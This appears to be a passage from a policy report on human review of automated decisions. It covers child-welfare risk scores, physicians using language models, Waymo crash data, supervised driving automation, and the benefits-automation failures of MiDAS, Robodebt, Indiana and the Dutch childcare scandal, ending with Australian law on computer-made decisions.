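Like the lender's reviewer who never reports a pattern, the workers corrected one family's score after another but don't seem to have noticed that the tool was miscounting. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that the display might instead have discouraged them from opening the original records.

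The study is observational, its "true" score is only what the model would have produced from correct data, and most of the errors were small. But it covers trained people making real decisions about children, which no laboratory study can reproduce.

The type of task may be one reason the screeners resisted wrong scores when the radiologists didn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do. That pattern fits the radiologists and the recruiters, but it fits the screeners less well, since they were also predicting behavior and did not reject the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71 percent of truly high-risk reports, up from 58 percent.

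Whether reviewers have information independent of the tool explains more. The screeners had heard or read the details of the call, and they could open the county's records, which showed the family's correct history even when the tool had counted it as zero. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the models used only facts that the professionals could also see, so the professionals had nothing to add except their own preferences. The radiologists had the image, but those with more experience could get more from it without help.

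De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the screeners had time to look things up and had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who start after a tool arrives may never get into the habit of reading the raw records. If so, an office's catch rate could fall as staff turn over, even if the software and rules stay the same.

### Approving an agent's requests

Users of AI agents face a similar task when an agent asks permission to run a command, but experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often turn on automatic approval instead.

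Approval rates, like override rates, are a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests and two are harmful. A user who approves everything unread catches neither and has an approval rate of 100 percent. A user who reads each request and refuses only the harmful two has a rate of 99 percent.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the same difficulty in law. Proving that a machine biased a reviewer requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and people disagree about that in matters such as fair hiring. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Bias is easier to prove with coding agents, because an engineer can often establish afterwards whether a command was harmful. A company could therefore measure how often its users catch bad requests by sending them some that it knows to be bad, as Dratsch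 and colleagues did with mammograms.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

A reviewer who catches some of a machine's errors may still be worse than no reviewer, if they introduce more errors than they catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that people with a decision aid often do no better than people without one. When the aid does help, people using it often still do worse than the machine alone.

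*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial, published in 2024, that compared physicians working without a large language model, physicians working with one, and the model alone. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use the model as well as their ordinary references, and the others had only the references. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

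A simple example shows why a good adviser can make so little difference. Suppose a machine answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor 75 percent (invented figures), and that their mistakes are independent. At least one of them is right 97.5 percent of the time, so together they could in principle do much better than the machine. But they disagree on 30 percent of questions, and the machine is right in three quarters of those disagreements. A doctor who settles them by tossing a coin gets 82.5 percent of all questions right, more than the doctor alone but less than the machine. To beat the machine, the doctor must choose the right answer in more than 75 percent of disagreements, which requires recognizing when the machine is wrong.

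The task is easier when the doctor is more accurate than the machine. A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time can keep their own answer by default and change it only when the machine's output reveals something they missed. Adding a machine to a good reviewer is therefore more promising than adding a weaker reviewer to a good machine. But institutions are most eager to automate when the machine is already more accurate than the reviewer.

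The trial used written cases, so someone had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to record. A physician who does that work supplies information the machine would otherwise lack. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested advice given during the conversation and also found signs of overreliance. The paper also cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and work suggesting that training in the use of AI increases the benefit. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the physician's judgment now adds less on written cases than it did then. The case for keeping the physician therefore depends increasingly on what they can find out for themselves.

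### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis provide the most evidence on what happens when a company removes the human. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published this independent study.

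Companies had to report even minor driverless crashes, such as a scraped undercarriage, to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read each driverless crash report and counted only crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.1.

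If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 is compatible with a long-run average of 49 to 82, so the reduction could plausibly be anything from 60 to 76 percent. Results by city are much less certain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which ordinary drivers would have had roughly two crashes.

The method also depends on the companies' own descriptions of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify the same kind of report and found that the descriptions often leave out important facts. Of 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not worth reporting to police, nearly always because the description never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues may therefore have missed some crashes. But Waymo would have needed about 200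 crashes to match the human rate, so even if they missed half of its crashes, its rate would still be 37 percent lower than the human rate.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. Its cars had about three crashes of the more serious kind, where average drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction in these crashes could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

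| Type of crash with an injury | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

### Safer than which human?

Most of the dispute over these figures is about the human benchmark. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a paper on self-driving software, points out that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but an unlivable standard.

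Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the current situation, which includes drunk drivers. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Both sides have a point, since they are answering different questions. For a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, the average crash rate is a reasonable benchmark if the taxis replace average driving, but it is too generous to Waymo if they mostly replace professional taxi drivers or bus journeys. A careful driver would need an injury crash rate below a fifth of the average to match Waymo's figures. Some drivers may achieve that, but they can't be identified from public data.

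The measured reduction also depends on which streets the benchmark covers. Teoh and colleagues found a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark toward the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Across all cities, however, the two analyses found reductions in injury crashes of 81 and 82 percent.

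None of this isolates the effect of removing a reviewer. The ideal test would compare the same Waymo car with and without a safety driver. In the IIHS study, 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened under supervision, but Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the supervised crash rate. Waymo's cars also still get help from remote workers. Crash figures leave out other kinds of harm, such as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

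### A lower total can fall on different people

Driverless cars reduce some kinds of crashes far more than others. Rear-end collisions would make up about one in six of the average driver's injury crashes, but they are nearly half of Waymo's. In most of these, another vehicle hits the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. Jang's analysis, which covers all driverless operators, found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

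Jang found that the car was empty in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66 percent of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap. Removing the driver has a real benefit, because an absent driver can't be hurt, but the whole reduction in injuries may not apply to a passenger or to somebody in the car behind.

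In these figures every listed group, including pedestrians and cyclists, is still better off, but that may not be true elsewhere. The generic lending model in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made fewer mistakes than the fair one, and it strongly favored men. A bank that adopted it could reduce its total errors while refusing more women who would have repaid. Knowing whether a system is safer for a particular group requires counting the harms to that group separately.

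### The takeover problem

Many cars on sale today are partly automated. Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise steer and control speed, but require the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising such a system wears down the driver's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

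Someone already driving knows what is in the next lane and has their hands on the wheel, but a daydreaming supervisor of an automated car must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and then act. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 95 feet each second, so if this takes four seconds, the car travels about 380 feet before the supervisor does anything useful. The supervisor is also likely to be needed in difficult situations, since the system handles the easy ones itself.

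Improving the software can make a partly automated car more dangerous if the driver pays less attention as a result. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ordinary drivers crash 4 times per million miles, and that the automated car makes 20 errors per million miles that will cause a crash unless the driver intervenes. That is one error every 50,000 miles, or several years of driving for most people. A driver who watches closely prevents 95 percent of these crashes, leaving one per million miles. Engineers then halve the number of errors to 10. If the driver, who now almost never has to do anything, relaxes and prevents only half the crashes, there are 5 per million miles, which is more than with the old software or with no automation.

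A company can avoid relying on a supervisor to catch the car's failures by leaving the human in charge of the driving or by building a car that doesn't need rescuing. If engineers reduced failures to one per million miles, the car would be safer than an ordinary driver even with nobody watching. But removing the supervisor from a car that fails 10 times per million miles would make it more dangerous, because all 10 failures would become crashes. Supervised automation is worse than both human driving and full automation only when the driverless car is much more capable than the supervised one.

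It is less clear how often this happens on real roads. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* cites industry figures of about 1.5 million miles between minor collisions with partial automation, compared with 0.23 million for the average driver, which would be a large improvement. But the paper also warns that early users of supervised systems may be unusually attentive, and may use them on easier roads and in better weather. A takeover is least likely to fail in those conditions.

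The takeover problem also arises with coding agents. A user who returns to one after two hours and finds a request to change a database must reconstruct what has happened before they can judge the request. Unlike a car on a highway, the agent can wait while they do so.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer most needs information that does not come through the system under review. Allegheny County's screeners could check a score against the family's records. A reviewer who reads only the software's own summary has much less evidence to check, because the summary is likely to repeat the software's mistakes. Jang's AI model had this difficulty with the crash reports. Data on where the vehicles touched identified 26 crashes in which the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but the model, working from the operators' descriptions, classified only 7 of them that way, even though it was instructed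 to use the point of contact alone.

Reviewers also need time to use that information. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure and complicated tasks to greater reliance on decision aids. An office could give its reviewers more time per case without hiring anyone by sending them fewer cases, but it would need a way to choose the ones most likely to be wrong. If it sent them a random tenth, they would never see about nine in ten errors, although they could still find a pattern in the errors they did see.

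A reviewer who is able to reject an AI's recommendation may still lack the authority to do so in practice. The screeners closed a third of the reports labeled mandatory even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so a moderate obstacle does not necessarily stop people from using their judgment. By contrast, the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that wants its staff to override discriminatory refusals has to tell them so, and it can't penalize them when an override costs it money.

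Finally, reviewers need to find out whether they were right. The same professionals complained that they couldn't, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Some jobs provide feedback as part of the work, as when a screener orders an investigation and a social worker visits the family and reports back. In lending, an officer who approves a bad loan will eventually see it default, but one who lets a wrongful refusal stand will never learn that the applicant would have repaid, unless the applicant challenges the decision.

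## What happened when software carried out decisions on benefits and debts?

Benefits agencies in Michigan, Australia and Indiana each replaced some of their caseworkers' work with software or remote processing, then relied on the people affected to report mistakes. Many of these people had moved house or stopped claiming benefits years before. The faults lasted about two years in Michigan and Indiana and more than four in Australia.

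### Michigan's fraud findings

Until 2013, staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed suspected fraud before the agency accused anyone. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, urged the agency to change a culture in which staff saw fraud findings as too punitive, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* in *Cahoo*, a lawsuit by five claimants. CSG also advised that new software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the software make the decisions. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the entire fraud investigation unit, as Gilman recounts in *Code and Consequences* (2026).

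The new system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire when the two differed. It issued a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 by mail. It did the same to anyone who chose certain answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to mislead. MiDAS could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

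MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. The claimant then owed the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and had 30 days to appeal. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS had their tax refunds seized, and the agency could also garnish their wages. The process could run from the first flag to the seizure without anyone at the agency reading the file.

A common error came from spreading a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have earned money in all 13 weeks, including weeks when they truthfully reported no earnings. MiDAS recorded one *Cahoo* plaintiff, Khadija Cole, as earning exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, though hardly anyone earns the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks. It billed her $4,706 plus an $18,824 penalty. Cole later admitted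 fraud in a court settlement with the agency, so her case doesn't show that she owed nothing.

Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency opened more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency's income from fraud cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year, and that the agency called the system a huge success. The director switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. A month later a federal official warned her that an automated system is not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

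The agency then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. As it reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. The often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.

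In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. These people owed at most the overpayment, but the agency had demanded up to five times that amount. Gilman reports that people lost homes and jobs because of the accusations. Her article gives the number of bankruptcies as more than 1,000 in one passage and over 11,000 in another.

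Undoing the findings took much longer than making them. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, but people who had lost money also wanted damages. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages if it takes their property without due process and no other adequate remedy exists. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the suit began. About 3,200 people shared it, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), for an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. By its own account, the agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard qualified for the settlement, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

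The *Cahoo* plaintiffs also sued FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG, which managed the project. FAST argued that it had only followed the state's instructions, but the judge rejected this defense and kept both companies in the case. According to Gilman, the two contractors settled in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000. The last two officials in the suit had already won immunity on appeal.

### Australia's Robodebt

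Australia's welfare agency ran the scheme commonly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. Before the scheme, staff manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the official inquiry's overview, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). They could ask an employer what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight.

From 2016, an online system compared people's reported income with their tax records and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. By the end of that year, the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

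Averaging annual income repeated Michigan's error over a longer period. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. The annual total is $26,000, so the system assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, and the student appears to have concealed $13,000 while on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income never changes, which is seldom true of people who move on and off benefits.

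The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to show that the agency hadn't overpaid them, often with payslips from several years earlier. Anyone who had thrown them away owed the debt by default, and the agency used debt collectors and seized tax refunds to recover it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the rules on calculating income in Australia's social security law. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

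Some officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging income this way. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal said the same in individual cases. The agency accepted those rulings for the people who had appealed and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn of the rulings. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials.

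The scheme ended when the government conceded a test case in November 2019. The plaintiff, Deanna Amato, had learned of her debt when the agency took her tax refund. The government agreed to refund or cancel the unlawful debts, and in 2020 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million, less than A$300 per person. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, found that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. After the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence, the plaintiffs' lawyers challenged the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

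### Indiana's missing caseworkers

Indiana automated less than Michigan or Australia but still cut many people off from benefits. Until 2007, each family receiving food stamps, Medicaid or cash assistance had a caseworker in a county office, who collected its documents and knew its history. Under a contract with IBM worth more than $1 billion, the state moved much of this work to call centers, a website and a central office that scanned documents. Whichever worker was free took the next task on a case.

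State employees still made the final decision on eligibility. But if a document went missing or an applicant missed a telephone interview, the state could refuse or end benefits for "failure to cooperate". In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), Indiana's Supreme Court ruled that the state's notices explained too little to satisfy due process. An applicant who had sent in twenty documents might learn of the refusal but not which document was missing.

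Indiana introduced the system in stages and stopped after about two thirds of its counties, so economists could compare those counties with the rest. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because a recession began during the rollout. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used records covering nearly 3 million recipients to estimate that after one year the change had reduced enrollment in food stamps by 15 percent, in cash assistance by 24 percent and in Medicaid by 4 percent. The comparison between counties is imperfect because Indiana didn't choose them at random. Some of those who left the programs may also no longer have qualified.

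Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference between the programs to how hard it was for people already enrolled to prove their eligibility again. They also found that the change pushed out the needier people among those already receiving benefits, but screened out the less needy among new applicants. One possible reason is that people in desperate need will persist with an application but have more trouble keeping up with renewals, because they move more often or lose their phone service. A study of only the average need of everyone enrolled could have missed both effects.

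Indiana's governor cancelled the IBM contract in October 2009, and the state brought back local caseworkers while keeping parts of the new system. After years of litigation, a court ordered IBM to pay about $78 million in damages to the state, whose own notices the Supreme Court had found inadequate.

### From a check beforehand to an appeal afterwards

In all three places, the agency stopped checking files carefully before acting and left the people affected to object afterwards. Unlike a check before the decision, which covers everyone even though it won't catch every error, an appeal covers only those who notice the decision, understand it and persist until somebody hears them.

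Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of wrongly accused people notice in time, 60 percent of those understand what they have to disprove, and half of those complete an appeal. Even if every appeal succeeded, only 18 in 100 would clear their names. A reviewer who caught 60 percent of the errors beforehand would have spared 60 in 100 the accusation.

The actual proportion in Michigan may have been even lower. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, and some of those claimants presumably lost. The later review identified about nine times as many wrong fraud findings among people who had never appealed.

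Kristen Mendyk, another *Cahoo* plaintiff, says she didn't know there was anything to appeal. The agency wrote to her old address and its letters kept coming back, but it still collected $5,984 from her wages and tax refunds. She accepted that she should have kept her address up to date and that she had mistakenly misreported her wages. Another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, gave the agency her new address, but it never sent the questionnaire again. If an official had had to approve each seizure, they might have seen the returned mail in the file.

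A notice may not explain what the person has to disprove. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each paycheck and reported the result as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had earned each week, so the figures differed and MiDAS found fraud. A caseworker could have resolved this with one question. Martin took a year and a half to win her case, and learned the details of the charge only at the end.

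In December 2014, Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910. He understood the accusation and protested on time. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June and did not read his evidence and void its findings until September. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals had peaked that April at more than 26,000 cases. Claimants who called the collections department to dispute a finding were told to hang up and call another number, and the head of its overpayment unit had no power to stop collection.

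Courts can treat an appeal as more of a safeguard than it is in practice. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), which gave the two officials immunity, the Sixth Circuit listed five stages of review open to an accused claimant, from asking the agency to reconsider to suing in state court. It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices before losing any money. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that the notices were inadequate, but it did not decide whether they were. The later stages of review are of no practical use to a claimant who never reads the first notice.

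One advantage of an appeal over a silent check of the file is that the claimant can supply facts the agency lacks. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency attributed 15 percent of its reversals up to then to new information from contacting the claimant. A reviewer who only reread the records would have missed those errors. It is safest for an official to reach the person and hear their answer before the agency takes any money.

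### Officials did the checking in the Netherlands

Human checks before decisions were made did not prevent the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the country's tax authority used software to score families' claims for fraud risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand but was not told why the software had selected them.

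The officials worked under a rule that let the authority reclaim a whole year's benefit from parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't prove it had paid a €200 contribution might owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

Gilman reports that the authority accused as many as 30,000 parents, disproportionately those with low incomes or from ethnic minorities. The parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out what evidence was missing. More than 1,600 children went into foster care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims up to €30,000 each, though the payments have been slow.

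Officials checked the cases, but they lacked the access to family histories and the permission to disagree with the tool that had helped child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry criticized a "basic attitude of mistrust" toward parents, based on an assumption that 80 percent were fraudsters. An official who holds that view and follows an all-or-nothing rule will confirm most accusations, however long they spend on each one. A check before the decision can cover every family, but it protects them only if the official can decide in their favor.

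The software still did harm of its own through the way it selected families to check. According to figures Gilman cites, it was about 3.5 times as likely to flag people of foreign descent as other people. Even scrupulous officials would have applied the harsh rule mostly to families the software had unfairly selected.

### How much of the harm came from automation?

Averaging produced false debts whether staff or software applied it. In Michigan, staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as MiDAS. When the agency had reviewed about half of the cases in which staff took some part, averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals. In Australia, the first stage of Robodebt, which Services Australia calls the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", relied on averaging before the online system existed.

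Automation made the findings in Michigan less accurate, if the cases the computer decided alone were comparable to those it passed to an investigator. The agency reversed 44 percent of the findings that went to an investigator. If it had needed to reverse only that share of the computer's findings, about 16,500 fewer would have been wrong. This estimate is rough because the two groups of cases may have differed.

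The increase in volume probably mattered more. If the agency had pursued a fifth as many cases, about its usual rate before MiDAS, and still got 44 percent of them wrong, it would have made about 5,500 wrong findings instead of 44,000. Managers chose some of that increase, and they could have ordered staff to accuse more people without automation. But they would have needed many more staff, some of whom would have balked. CSG's complaint about the agency's culture suggests that caseworkers had been softening a harsh law by seldom invoking it. Automation removed that restraint without changing the law's penalties.

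Michigan's legislature set the fourfold penalty, but the agency chose to collect from people like Bauserman while they were still disputing the debt. It could have stopped collecting during disputes without hiring any reviewers. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's agency pause recovery while a person contests a debt, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue.

Officials could still learn of the faults when software made the decisions. Stephen Geskey, one of the two Michigan officials who won immunity, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice was not followed. Australian officials had their lawyers' advice, and Dutch officials misled parliament about their system. Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. Many of the others concern legal advice, debt collection, and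 ways for frontline staff to report problems to managers.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified. The 22,589 findings that went to an investigator might well have met that rule, but the agency reversed 44 percent of them.

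## How does a person challenge a decision that no official made?

A person can appeal only if an agency has made a decision. Michigan's and Australia's benefits agencies accepted that they had made decisions, but when a computer sends a letter that no official has read, an agency may argue that it decided nothing. The Australian Taxation Office won a case on that argument in 2018.

### A letter that was not a decision

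In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,788, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After some phone calls, an official in Hobart typed details into a template, and the computer system produced and sent a letter. It stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115 by January 30, and that this "payout figure" included estimated interest. Pintarich had asked for the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money, and his bank lent it after seeing the letter. He paid the full amount on time. The office then told his accountant that it was still considering the request, and later that it had issued the letter in error.

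In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that Pintarich's payment would clear his whole debt. The official testified that he hadn't read the letter before it went out and hadn't meant it to mention interest. He had also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much interest. Two of the judges ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter.

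A letter from the office can therefore look final, carry a senior official's name and still not bind the office. The recipient can't check whether it does, because the evidence is in the official's memory and the agency's files. The majority accepted that people might see this as unfair and be unsure which letters to trust, but thought such cases would be rare. Pintarich might have done better to argue that the letter formed a contract. The judges raised that argument themselves at the hearing, but concluded that it was too late to introduce it.

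The ruling also complicates review. Courts and tribunals generally review decisions, and if a decision requires a mental process, a program running overnight may never make one. The majority did not go that far. They were asking whether the office had already used its power to waive the interest, and said that earlier cases about which decisions a court can review gave them little help. Taken literally, their test could even help someone who receives an unfavorable letter, since a debt notice that nobody thought about would not be a valid decision either. But that person would have to sue to prove it, possibly after the agency had seized their tax refund.

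Justice Kerr dissented. He reasoned that if an official dictated a letter, a typist got it wrong and the official signed it without reading it, the letter would plainly count as a decision, and he compared Pintarich's letter to that one. He thought the court should ask whether the agency was acting within its normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. The letter passed that test because it came from the official handling the taxpayer's request, whereas a tax demand from a dog catcher would fail. He thought the majority's requirement of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already used software to make decisions in bulk. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, and noted that Pintarich's bank had relied on the letter too.

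Kerr had the better argument. His test uses evidence that the recipient can see, and it still lets an agency correct mistakes through existing procedures. The majority's test allows an agency to benefit from not reading its own letters. The High Court nevertheless refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, saying it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

### Australia's response, one statute at a time

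Australia's parliament has written provisions into individual statutes that allow a computer to make particular decisions, but it has not replaced the majority's test with a general rule. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, count 46 such provisions by 2024, many without any safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on drafting legislation, says that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision, and that the statute must name an official, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible for it. Usually the law then treats the computer's decision as that official's own.

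Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for people with disabilities and processes more than 660,000 claims a day. In August 2026 Parliament passed a law allowing the scheme's chief executive to arrange for computer programs to act under certain provisions, mostly about paying claims. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026) explains that the law treats whatever an authorized program does as the chief executive's action "for all purposes". The agency therefore could not escape review of the program's decision by arguing that no official had considered it.

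This is a legal fiction, since a chief executive would have to decide about 23 claims every second to get through 660,000 in an eight-hour day. The fiction gives the affected person someone to challenge, and the agency must say in its notices when a computer took the action. The chief executive can also replace a computer's decision with a better one and backdate the new decision. But the law creates no right to have a computer's decision reviewed if the same decision by a human could not be reviewed. The law might not have helped Pintarich either, because an official produced his letter by filling in a template, and nobody had authorized a program to decide anything.

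The law also covers decisions that involve discretion or judgment. For these, the chief executive must first publish a procedure listing circumstances that a computer can check objectively and the result that always follows. The memorandum gives the example of approving a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. A case that fits none of the listed circumstances goes to a human. Brennan and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the bill, argue that the law should generally allow discretion to be automated only when the result clearly benefits the person. That seems a sensible limit, because a person wrongly refused a walking frame goes without it until they complain, which is worse than the money wasted by wrongly approving one.

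*Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by the American law professor Danielle Citron, anticipated the difficulty of challenging such rules. American law traditionally gives people a hearing when an official decides their case, and lets the public comment when an agency makes a general rule. Citron argued that software decides cases and makes rules at the same time, and escapes both protections. A programmer who translates policy into code can change the policy without any public process, and a hearing about one person's case is poorly suited to finding the change. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

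Citron proposed that systems record the rules they apply in each case, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. Australia's published procedures partly address this concern, because outsiders can read the rule before it harms anyone. But they don't extend the result of one person's challenge to everyone else under the same rule. During Robodebt, the agency accepted its losses in individual cases and kept using the same calculation.

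People also have to know that software was involved. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorized to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by Australia's privacy law must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their computer programs make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). A description in a privacy policy is still much less useful to an individual than a notice on the decision letter.

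A broader law may follow. The government has asked its attorney-general to develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. In September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would let humans override such decisions, but the government is unlikely to support it, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

### Article 22, condition by condition

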